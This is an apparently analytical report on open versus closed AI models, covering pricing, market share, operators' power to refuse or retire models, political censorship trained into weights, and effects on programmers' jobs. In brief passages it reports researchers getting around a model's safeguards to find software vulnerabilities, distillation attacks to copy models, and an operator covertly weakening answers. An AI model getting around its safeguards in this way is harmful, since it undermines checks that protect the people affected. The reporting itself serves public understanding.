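Kimi costs half as much as Opus on work like that in DeepSWE. On whole programs, Opus is slightly cheaper even before counting the time people lose to failed attempts, and Kimi would fail about twice for every success. Anthropic could charge more than $22 for a whole program and still keep a well-informed customer.

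For many writers, the cost is too small to matter. A novelist who generates 20,000 tokens a day would pay about 20 cents a day for Kimi's output or 40 cents for Opus's.

### Why most buyers passed up cheaper models in 2025

Nagle and Yue collected each model's daily usage and price on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. For each open model, they used the lowest price any host offered. They added test scores from Artificial Analysis and from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

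Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, yet they processed about 80 percent of the tokens and brought in over 95 percent of the revenue. Open models scored about 90 percent as high as closed ones on a test of PhD-level science questions. In one week of September, closed models from the ten largest developers brought in $4.2 million and open ones $142,000.

After adjusting for differences in price and test scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were still used 63 to 88 percent less than closed ones, though some versions of the analysis were too imprecise to rule out chance. Many customers paid more for a model with lower scores. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was used far more than Alibaba's open Qwen 235B, although it cost $2 per million tokens rather than 18 cents and answered 67 percent of the science questions correctly rather than 75 percent.

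To estimate what such choices cost, Nagle and Yue looked for every closed model that had an open rival with both a higher score and a lower price. They calculated what its users would have paid for the open model instead. Total spending on OpenRouter fell by 57 to 80 percent, depending on the test and on how they chose the replacement. They applied the median, 70.6 percent, to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

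$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion

The size of the market is one weak point in this estimate. Nagle and Yue extrapolated it from a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that covered the first half of 2025. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which Menlo published in December, put companies' spending on access to models through programming interfaces (APIs) at $12.5 billion for the whole year. Using that total would reduce the saving to about $8.8 billion, though the total leaves out some cloud services and may be too low for this purpose.

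OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the market. Its data exclude local inference and subscriptions such as ChatGPT, which many writers use. Its customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they may be more willing than most to try open ones. If so, Nagle and Yue argue, buyers elsewhere would be passing up even larger savings.

A more basic problem is that test scores leave out much of what buyers pay for. A closed model may be more reliable or write better prose, and a large supplier may accept legal responsibility when something goes wrong. The estimate also ignores the work of switching. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood quotes Nagle's explanation that firms build and refine whole systems around one closed model. Part of the $24.8 billion is therefore a fair price for quality or for avoiding the work of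 switching. Another part comes from mistakes, such as the belief that using an open model makes private data public. Nagle and Yue can't tell how large each part is.

They also estimated that without open models, the people using them would have paid a combined $350 million to $1.23 billion more in 2025. The amount is small partly because cheap closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, were also available. Most of the benefit of low prices in 2025 therefore didn't depend on open weights, unless the closed models were cheap because open ones existed. The calculation can't test that possibility because it holds closed models' prices fixed.

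### Why market shares disagree

By August 2026, open models had overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens that month were open. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open models' share at 69.1 percent in a mid-2026 snapshot. OpenRouter reports that DeepSeek alone received 31.8 percent of requests in the week beginning November 2, while Anthropic received 5.8 percent.

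Menlo's survey of 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025 produced a very different figure. Tully and colleagues estimated that Anthropic had 40 percent of companies' API use, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, for a combined 88 percent. Open models had 11 percent, down from 19 percent a year earlier. These shares imply a concentration index of at least 2,770, far above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

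| Source | Period | What it measures | Open models' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 21% |
| Nagle and Yue | May–September 2025 | Revenue on OpenRouter | 4% |
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | API use by American companies, weighted by spending | 11% |
| Tunguz | Mid-2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 69% |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting tokens in one case and money in another. If open models process 20.67 percent of tokens and closed ones cost six times as much, the open models' share of revenue is:

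20.67 ÷ (20.67 + 6 × 79.33) ≈ 4.2 percent

At the same price ratio, even 69 percent of tokens would bring in only about 27 percent of revenue. Vercel, a cloud company that also passes requests on to many AI developers, tracks shares of both tokens and spending for the same customers. In its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), four makers of open models account for 36 percent of tokens in July 2026 but only 8.6 percent of spending. The other models on the service cost about six times as much per token, close to the ratio Nagle and Yue found a year earlier.

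The customers differ as well. A small company that compares models every week is more likely than a bank with a long contract to use OpenRouter, and the bank is more likely to appear in Menlo's survey. The dates matter too, because open models' share of tokens on Vercel's service had been only 11 percent in April 2026. Menlo's 88 percent is over a year old and may no longer hold.

Even surveys of similar companies disagree. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of companies' spending at about 56 percent, twice Menlo's figure. Both firms invest in AI companies, and Menlo owns part of Anthropic, which came first in Menlo's survey. The spending figures are a better guide to pricing power than the token counts, because they show where buyers accept high prices. Closed developers still received most of the spending in mid-2026.

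### Why teams give up open models

Switching to a new model involves the work of running it. In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51 percent of those who used open models had them in production, meaning in a product or system in regular use, compared with 63 percent of those who used closed models.

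Mozilla also compared developers who still used open models with those who had stopped. The two groups mentioned cost and legal compliance about equally often, but those who had stopped were more likely to mention operational problems. Of all respondents, 24 percent named maintenance and updates as a challenge, 23 percent named complex deployment, and 22 percent named a lack of specialised support.

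Large companies weren't much more successful than small ones at getting open models into production. The share with closed models in production rose from 54 percent at small businesses to 73 percent at large enterprises, while the share for open models stayed between 53 and 57 percent. SlashData concludes that companies can't solve the problems of deploying open models just by spending more or hiring experts. Another explanation is that large companies have stricter rules about suppliers, which established closed developers can meet more easily.

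Mozilla promotes open-source AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate these difficulties. A team that buys from a host avoids many of them, because the host maintains the servers. The team still has to test new versions and adapt its tools, as it would with a closed model.

### Whether an unused alternative lowers prices

A firm can benefit from an open model without using it, if a closed developer lowers its price to keep the firm as a customer. Nagle and Yue consider this likely but did not test it. If they are right, prices for closed models should fall most where an open model comes closest in quality.

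Events in the summer of 2026 fit that prediction. On July 30, OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens (Lv, 2026, *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*). Luna was three weeks old, and DeepSeek was releasing its V4 Flash model at 28 cents. A week later, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with Luna, so writers who had never heard of DeepSeek may have gained from the competition. Anthropic, whose best models had no equally good open rival, kept charging $25 for output from Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, 2026, *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero*).

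However, V4 Flash processed about three times as many tokens as Luna on OpenRouter in the first week of August. OpenAI also faced new closed models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. SpaceXAI was selling Grok 4.5, its best coding model, at the price OpenAI had first charged for Luna. PitchBook estimates that Meta charged close to cost or less, which it can afford because its income comes from advertising. Prices were also falling anyway. By Mozilla's count, the price of the cheapest model at the level of GPT-4 fell about 60-fold over 45 months, or by about two-thirds each year.

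Other evidence suggests that closed developers often keep their prices the same. Between May and September 2025, prices within each family of models hardly changed, although open models were catching up. On Vercel's service, the average price per token fell by 13.6 percent in July 2026 because customers moved to cheaper models. If they had kept using the same mix of models as in June, the average would have stayed flat. OpenAI's price cut came too late in the month to affect the average much.

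These figures use list prices, so they would miss a private discount. A large company could use Kimi's price to negotiate a better contract with Anthropic without ever running Kimi, but only if it could really leave Anthropic. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports a mid-2025 survey in which only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. On Vercel's service, teams can switch models by changing one line of code. Three in four of the larger teams there changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July 2026.

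A cheaper closed model can also limit what AI companies can charge. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list price as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a firm could have cut the cost of the $22 coding job to $11 by switching to Sol, without using an open model. Open weights make a low price more likely to last, because any host that can run Kimi may undercut the others, while only OpenAI sets the price of Sol. Existing evidence can't show how much OpenAI would have charged for Sol if open models hadn't existed.

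### Buyers who keep paying for the best model

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in June 2026 that cheap open models won't take away the leading developers' high margins. People who depend on coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, get so much more done that they will keep paying for the best one. Lambert would pay $2,000 a month. The leading developers can also design the model, its tools and the servers to work together, whereas an open model has to work in many different settings. He expects a few companies to dominate this market, as a few do in cloud computing.

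Lambert expects open models to serve a larger but less profitable market. Competition among the many companies supplying computing, tools and custom training will keep prices low. A firm will choose a model that is good enough for a particular task and keep it, because setting up another is expensive.

Spending on Vercel's service supports the first half of this argument. In July 2026, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, while Anthropic received over four-fifths of the money. Across all uses, Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 times that of other developers in June to 4.4 times in July, partly because Claude Fable 5, an expensive model, returned after a three-week suspension. Since customers could switch easily, they must have believed the quality was worth the higher price.

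Competition from open models may remove a reason for Anthropic to cut its prices. When the customers who care most about price leave for DeepSeek, those who remain are willing to pay more. A price cut would then attract few new customers and reduce revenue from existing ones. Customers who switch to open models would save money, but those who need the best model would see no benefit.

But the $2,000 that Lambert would pay is the value of having a coding agent at all. The most a company can charge depends on how much better its agent is than the best open one. If an open agent saves a programmer 30 hours a month and a closed one saves 33, the closed one saves only three more hours, worth $180 at $60 an hour. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, told Axios that at some point the next model stops mattering to a customer. In programming, that would happen only if customers' tasks stopped getting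 harder, and so far many programmers have given better models larger jobs.

### When makers of open models raise prices

Open models can become more expensive too, which raises the limit on what companies can charge for closed ones. Rai (2026) reports in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that DeepSeek raised its prices on August 16, 2026. The price of V4 Flash output rose from 28 cents per million tokens to $1.32 at busy times and 66 cents at other times. Output from the larger V4 Pro rose from 87 cents to $3.96 and $1.98, respectively. At busy times, V4 Flash output now cost more than output from OpenAI's Luna.

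Mozilla describes this as the first increase in an open model's list price. But Lv reports that Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had already raised its API prices by 83 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and that its traffic still grew by 400 percent.

DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its resources more reasonably. Demand had grown so much that its service was becoming unreliable at busy times, and Lv writes that its losses were growing with use. If so, the old price was partly a subsidy, and competition between hosts could not have kept it that low for long. Competition also can't keep prices down when processors are scarce. If every host's machines are full, a host can charge more without losing customers.

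But DeepSeek could raise only its own prices. Other hosts were free to keep selling V4 Flash at the old price if they could run it for less, and customers could switch to them without changing models. When a closed developer raises its price, customers have to pay it to keep using the same model.

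## Who can refuse, change or withdraw a model

The developer of a closed model can raise the price, refuse a customer's requests, change how the model behaves, retire a version, exclude a country or a competitor, record the customer's work and close the account. People who run downloaded weights on their own machines avoid nearly all of this. They still get the values and political limits that the developer trained into the model, unless somebody retrains it.

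### What an operator can do to a customer

The operator, whoever runs the model on its servers, has these powers because every request passes through those servers. It can screen requests with a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts them into allowed and forbidden. It can also add instructions that the customer never sees, pass the request to a different model, or keep a copy of the question and answer. When a model runs on a personal computer, the computer's owner controls all these steps.

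| Operator's power | Does a download on the user's own machine remove it? | Does renting open weights from a host remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | Partly. Outside screening ends, but refusals learned in training remain | No. The host can add its own screening |
| Change the model's behaviour | Yes. The weights stay the same | No. The host can compress the weights further or add instructions |
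| Retire a version | Yes | No, but another host may still offer it |
| Exclude a region or a competitor | Yes in practice, though a licence may forbid some uses | No. The host can choose its customers, and a government can give it orders |
| Record the work | Yes, if the software sends nothing out | No |
| Close the account | Yes. There is no account | No, but the user can take the same model elsewhere |

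If a host refuses, changes or withdraws a model, its customers can usually switch to another host. But if only a few people want the model, other hosts may not find it worth running.

Even people who download a model depend on a company once, when they fetch the file. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that Nvidia bought Hugging Face, where most people download models, for nearly $13 billion in September 2026. Nvidia could remove a model from the site, but not from the computers of people who already have it.

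### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI moved all ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed older models, including GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how this disrupted the way some users worked. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Some of them had asked for more time to switch models for tasks such as developing creative ideas, and liked GPT-4o's warmer style.

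The reprieve lasted about six months. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The company's reasons were that it had improved the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Old models with few users are expensive to keep because fewer people share each processor, but 0.1 percent still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

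OpenAI also removed the replacement, GPT-5.1, from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after removing GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Both models remained available through the API, so programmers whose software called them directly could keep using them, but writers who worked in the chat application had to change models or learn to use the API.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of the model before the deadline. Without the weights, they could only imitate it. If OpenAI had released the weights, these users could have kept the original, along with its faults.

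### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and withdrew it three days later because of a US government order. The order barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

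Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities.

A programmer who had just adopted Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, because the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models. A downloaded model would have been safer from such an order, since no government can recall copies from computers it doesn't know about. But a programmer who wanted that protection would have had to use a weaker model from the start.

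### Answers that Anthropic weakened without telling users

A second dispute over Fable 5 began within hours of its release. The system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that Anthropic would weaken some answers about advanced AI development, such as how to build the systems that train large models. Users would not know when this happened. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and altering the model's internal calculations (Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

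Anthropic argued that recent models could speed up their own development. It already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it didn't want to help the developers most willing to break that rule. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Nathan Lambert calls it appalling to lose a tool he needs for his work without being told. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objects that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's.

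Anthropic apologised the next day and made the restriction visible. Flagged requests now go to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said, in an explanation Willison also quotes, that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, and that a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer innocent requests.

The restriction affected very few requests, but its secrecy mattered to many more people. A programmer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the operator interfered. Nobody can interfere this way with a model that runs on the programmer's own machine.

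In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues that the main problem was Anthropic's assumption that "the decision was theirs to make". This broader objection would apply equally to a visible refusal, or even a wise one. He doesn't favour openness at all costs, and wants governments, donors and companies to fund a shared research organisation with enough computing power to work on the most advanced models, which open weights alone would not provide.

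### Rival coding tools and Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic has also restricted companies that build products on Claude. In June 2025 it cut off most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding assistant that OpenAI was reportedly buying. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Kaplan also blamed a shortage of computing power.

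The next restrictions affected individual programmers. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools such as OpenCode, which had identified themselves as Anthropic's own software so that people could use their flat-rate Claude subscriptions in them. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* reports that the company mainly blamed technical instability. In April Anthropic stopped subscriptions from covering agent tools such as OpenClaw, though customers could still pay for each use, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). An agent that runs all day uses far more computing power than a person typing questions, so a flat fee may not cover its cost. But the rules also made outside tools less attractive than Anthropic's own.

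In May, Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, told its users about another change, in which Anthropic would put the use of outside tools into a separate billing pool. Google may even have closed accounts. In *Antigravity ban due usage of third party tool*, a post on Google's developer forum, Bruno describes losing access to the company's coding tool after linking it to OpenCode, though this is only one user's report.

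A company can also be refused because of who owns it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies that are more than 50 percent owned by firms based in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. A games studio in Portugal that was majority-owned by a Chinese company would lose access to Claude even if all its staff were Portuguese. Anthropic says Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that such customers could use Claude's output to train rival models.

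Open weights give such companies an alternative. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5. Moonshot can't take back the weights Cursor already has. But critics attacked Cursor for using a Chinese model, and one worry about such models is that they come with political limits.

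### Political limits that come with the weights

After a model has learned to predict text, developers give it much of its character by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the answers they prefer. This changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets the result. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with restrictions in the software around a model, which affect only the service that uses them. For example, Alibaba's service sometimes blocks a request to Qwen with an error from its content review. Someone running Qwen at home would never see that error, but would still get any refusals trained into the weights.

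CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's open model Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On average, the model's Chinese answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and its English answers with 7 percent. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but other researchers have also found high rates of state propaganda in Chinese-language answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (March 2026) reports state propaganda framing in 94 percent of Qwen's answers and 78 percent of DeepSeek's, based on reviewers' reading of 128 Chinese-language answers from four models to politically sensitive questions. GLM, another Chinese model, answered accurately, so a model's Chinese origin doesn't determine how it answers.

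Liu and colleagues tested whether these limits follow a political pattern or only reflect general caution. They asked ten models to help with lawful, peaceful activities, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. Each request came in versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests set in China than requests set in a foreign democracy or an invented country. They also refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the campaign supported the government.

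Comparisons between Chinese and American models are less conclusive. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, Pan and Xu asked 145 political questions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, and Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of them, while Western models refused 0 to 3 percent. Liu and colleagues tested newer models and found that the gap in refusal rates between the two groups was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But about a quarter of the possible ways to split the models into two groups produced a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

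Liu and colleagues couldn't separate limits in the weights from limits in the surrounding software, but the open-weight models they tested also responded differently to requests about China than to requests about other places. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights as well as in its online service.

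Closed American models have similar defaults, though probably weaker ones. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) links this pattern to state media in the training data. A developer can therefore pass on a government's views without intending to.

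These limits matter most to people who write about Chinese politics, especially in Chinese. A novelist writing in English about an Ohio family may never notice them, and most programmers may not either.

### What it takes to retrain a model

Someone who has downloaded the weights can try to change these defaults by fine-tuning. Changing all the weights takes about 8 bytes of memory per weight, based on the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, Qwen3.8-27B would need 216 GB. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 22,400 GB, which would fill the memory of 280 Nvidia H100 processors.

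Training a small set of added numbers is much cheaper. A model stores its weights in large grids. One of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights. Instead of changing all of them, the software trains two narrow grids of 4,096 by 16, which multiply together to give a correction for the whole large grid:

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent of the original

Suppose a newspaper wants Qwen3.8-27B to answer questions about Chinese history without political slant. It writes 2,000 sample answers of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times in training, for a total of 6 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

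6 × 27 billion × 6 million ≈ 970,000 trillion operations

An H100 that performs 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about 40 minutes, which costs $2 if it rents for $3 an hour. Writing the sample answers costs far more, about $13,000 if each takes ten minutes (333 hours in total) and the writers earn $40 an hour. The newspaper also needs somebody who can set up the training and check that the model hasn't become worse at other things.

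A model can also keep its slant after it stops refusing. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, describes versions of DeepSeek that developers had altered to answer forbidden questions, but the answers still followed the Chinese state's line. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of this slant. Their study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much each alteration reduced the slant.

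CTGT, a company that builds custom models, had more success with distillation, in which it trained a smaller model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Albergotti reports that when researchers asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek answered that there was no evidence of them, while the new model answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in internment-type facilities. CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts and concluded that the censorship had not carried over. However, it tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why. The new model may have learned little from DeepSeek's political answers because CTGT designed it for financial work. CTGT didn't remove the censorship from DeepSeek itself, and its distilled models scored far below Kimi on financial reasoning.

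The newspaper can therefore remove some of Alibaba's defaults, but a freelance journalist without $13,000 has to rely on a version someone else has retrained. Whoever retrained it sets the defaults and may add new restrictions. Colville and colleagues mention adaptations of Chinese models in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates that censor human rights content or promote a narrower idea of those rights.

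### The case for leaving control with the operator

People who can remove political censorship from an open model can also remove its safeguards against crime. The operator of a hosted model can watch for abuse, close the accounts responsible and correct a fault for every customer at once. If an open model writes insecure code, its developer can publish a better version, but people who don't hear about the problem will keep using the old one. People who want to misuse a model have a reason to keep the version with the weakest safeguards.

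After the Amazon report, Anthropic took about two weeks to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic designed it to block some probably harmless requests so that a slightly disguised dangerous request is still likely to fail. Anthropic admits that the new classifier therefore flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

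Operators can also make it harder for rivals to copy their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the amount of data copiers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic says it worries that copied models lack equally strong safeguards, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, though customers may have to pay for blocked requests.

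How much safety this control provides depends on what people can do with other models. In the Amazon case, Fable 5 had written code to exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Suspending Fable 5 therefore did little to limit attackers, while customers lost their best model for nearly three weeks. Control over Mythos 5 matters more. Anthropic says it finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, so an attacker could not switch to an equally good one.

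## Who gains and who loses in software work

People who can't program have gained the most new capability from AI coding tools, while young programmers have probably lost the most bargaining power. Almost all the evidence comes from closed models, and most of these effects would occur even if nobody had released an open one. Open weights clearly helped the coding-tool company Cursor, which used an open model to reduce its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI.

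### People who could not program

According to Anthropic, people outside the software professions succeed at coding tasks with its Claude Code agent almost as often as software engineers. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the agent, which writes, runs and corrects code on a user's instructions, between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic used AI classifiers to infer users' occupations from the transcripts where possible and to assess whether each session had achieved its purpose. "Verified" success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else.

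Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which bookkeeping rules a script must enforce. Users with at least an intermediate grasp of their task reached verified success in 28 to 33 percent of sessions, compared with 15 percent for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for other users. A shopkeeper who knows how goods move through the shop is therefore well placed to create a stock-control program.

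Anthropic sells Claude Code and couldn't see whether anyone used the finished programs. Occupation is also a rough guide to programming skill, since many scientists and financial analysts already write code. *Production with and by AI* (Conlon, 2026), a registered experiment, comes closer to testing usefulness. Participants design a web game with a coding agent and try to sell it to other participants. The experiment was due to end on September 30, 2026.

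Software that works isn't always safe to offer to the public. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) examines "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and accept the AI's code without reading it closely. Some early products looked finished but failed basic security scans because they had passwords written into the code or no check on who was logging in. The industry teams in the paper use vibe coding for prototypes and internal tools, but don't trust the code in customer-facing products until somebody has reviewed it. The shopkeeper can probably rely on a home-made stock list, but should pay a programmer to check an online shop that takes card payments.

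The shopkeeper gains bargaining power as a customer, because they can turn down a programmer's quote and build the simple version themselves. They gain much less as a worker. Any other shopkeeper can get a similar program the same way, so few people would pay for the skill.

### Junior programmers produce more but may learn less

The largest experiments on coding assistance tested GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested the next few lines of code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture offered Copilot to a random group of developers and withheld it from the rest for several months. The manufacturer offered it to everyone within a few weeks, in random order. The final sample had 4,867 developers.

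Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review. Because 30 to 40 percent of developers never tried Copilot, the researchers used the random offer of Copilot to estimate its effect on those who took it up. Developers who used Copilot completed 26 percent more pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true increase could plausibly lie between 6 and 46 percent.

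Newer employees seemed to benefit most from Copilot. At Microsoft, junior developers increased their output by 21 to 40 percent, depending on the measure, and senior developers by 7 to 16 percent, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. The effect on quality was also unclear. Reviewers at Microsoft approved code more often after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture a larger share of attempts to assemble the code into a working program failed.

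Developers who produce more with AI may learn less. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, report a randomised trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, who completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz. The group with AI scored 17 percent lower and wasn't significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked the AI to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher partly because they were more interested in learning.

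Coding agents may make this problem worse because they do more of the work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 59 computer science students at two American colleges wrote code with either an agent or a chatbot and then had to extend it. Students who used the agent were more productive on the first task, but they understood the code less well, which made it harder to extend.

Evidence from programming contests suggests that AI's effect on skill depends on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website that doesn't prevent people from using AI. Practice records with stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who had also qualified for elite contests. Those contests ban AI, so they may select people who practise with it more effectively.

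AI assistance makes hiring harder. Two graduates can submit equally good AI-assisted code even though only one of them could find the fault if it broke. An employer who sees only the finished code can't tell them apart, so the more skilled graduate can't use that code to argue for higher pay. A test without AI would show the difference, which would help the more skilled graduate and hurt the other.

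### Fewer jobs for young workers

Employers have been hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to the less exposed occupations, that leaves employment at:

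0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19 percent lower

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. It opened because employers hired fewer young people, while the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay didn't diverge in the same way, so young workers' weaker bargaining position has meant fewer jobs but doesn't seem to have lowered pay for those who are hired.

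Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to AI. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

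Employment among young programmers alone fell by a similar amount, 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan's summary of the 2025 version of the study. Technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring boom, and interest rates had risen. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap across the other exposed occupations when they left out technology firms and computer jobs, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain the whole gap.

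### Why senior programmers have kept their position

AI may speed up experienced programmers less, but so far employers still need them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own work, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

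METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The table compares the results with those from Copilot.

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI tools | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | 4,867 at three companies | 26% more tasks completed | 6% to 46% more |
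| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced | 19% more time per task | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% less time per task | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% less time per task | 15% less to 9% more |

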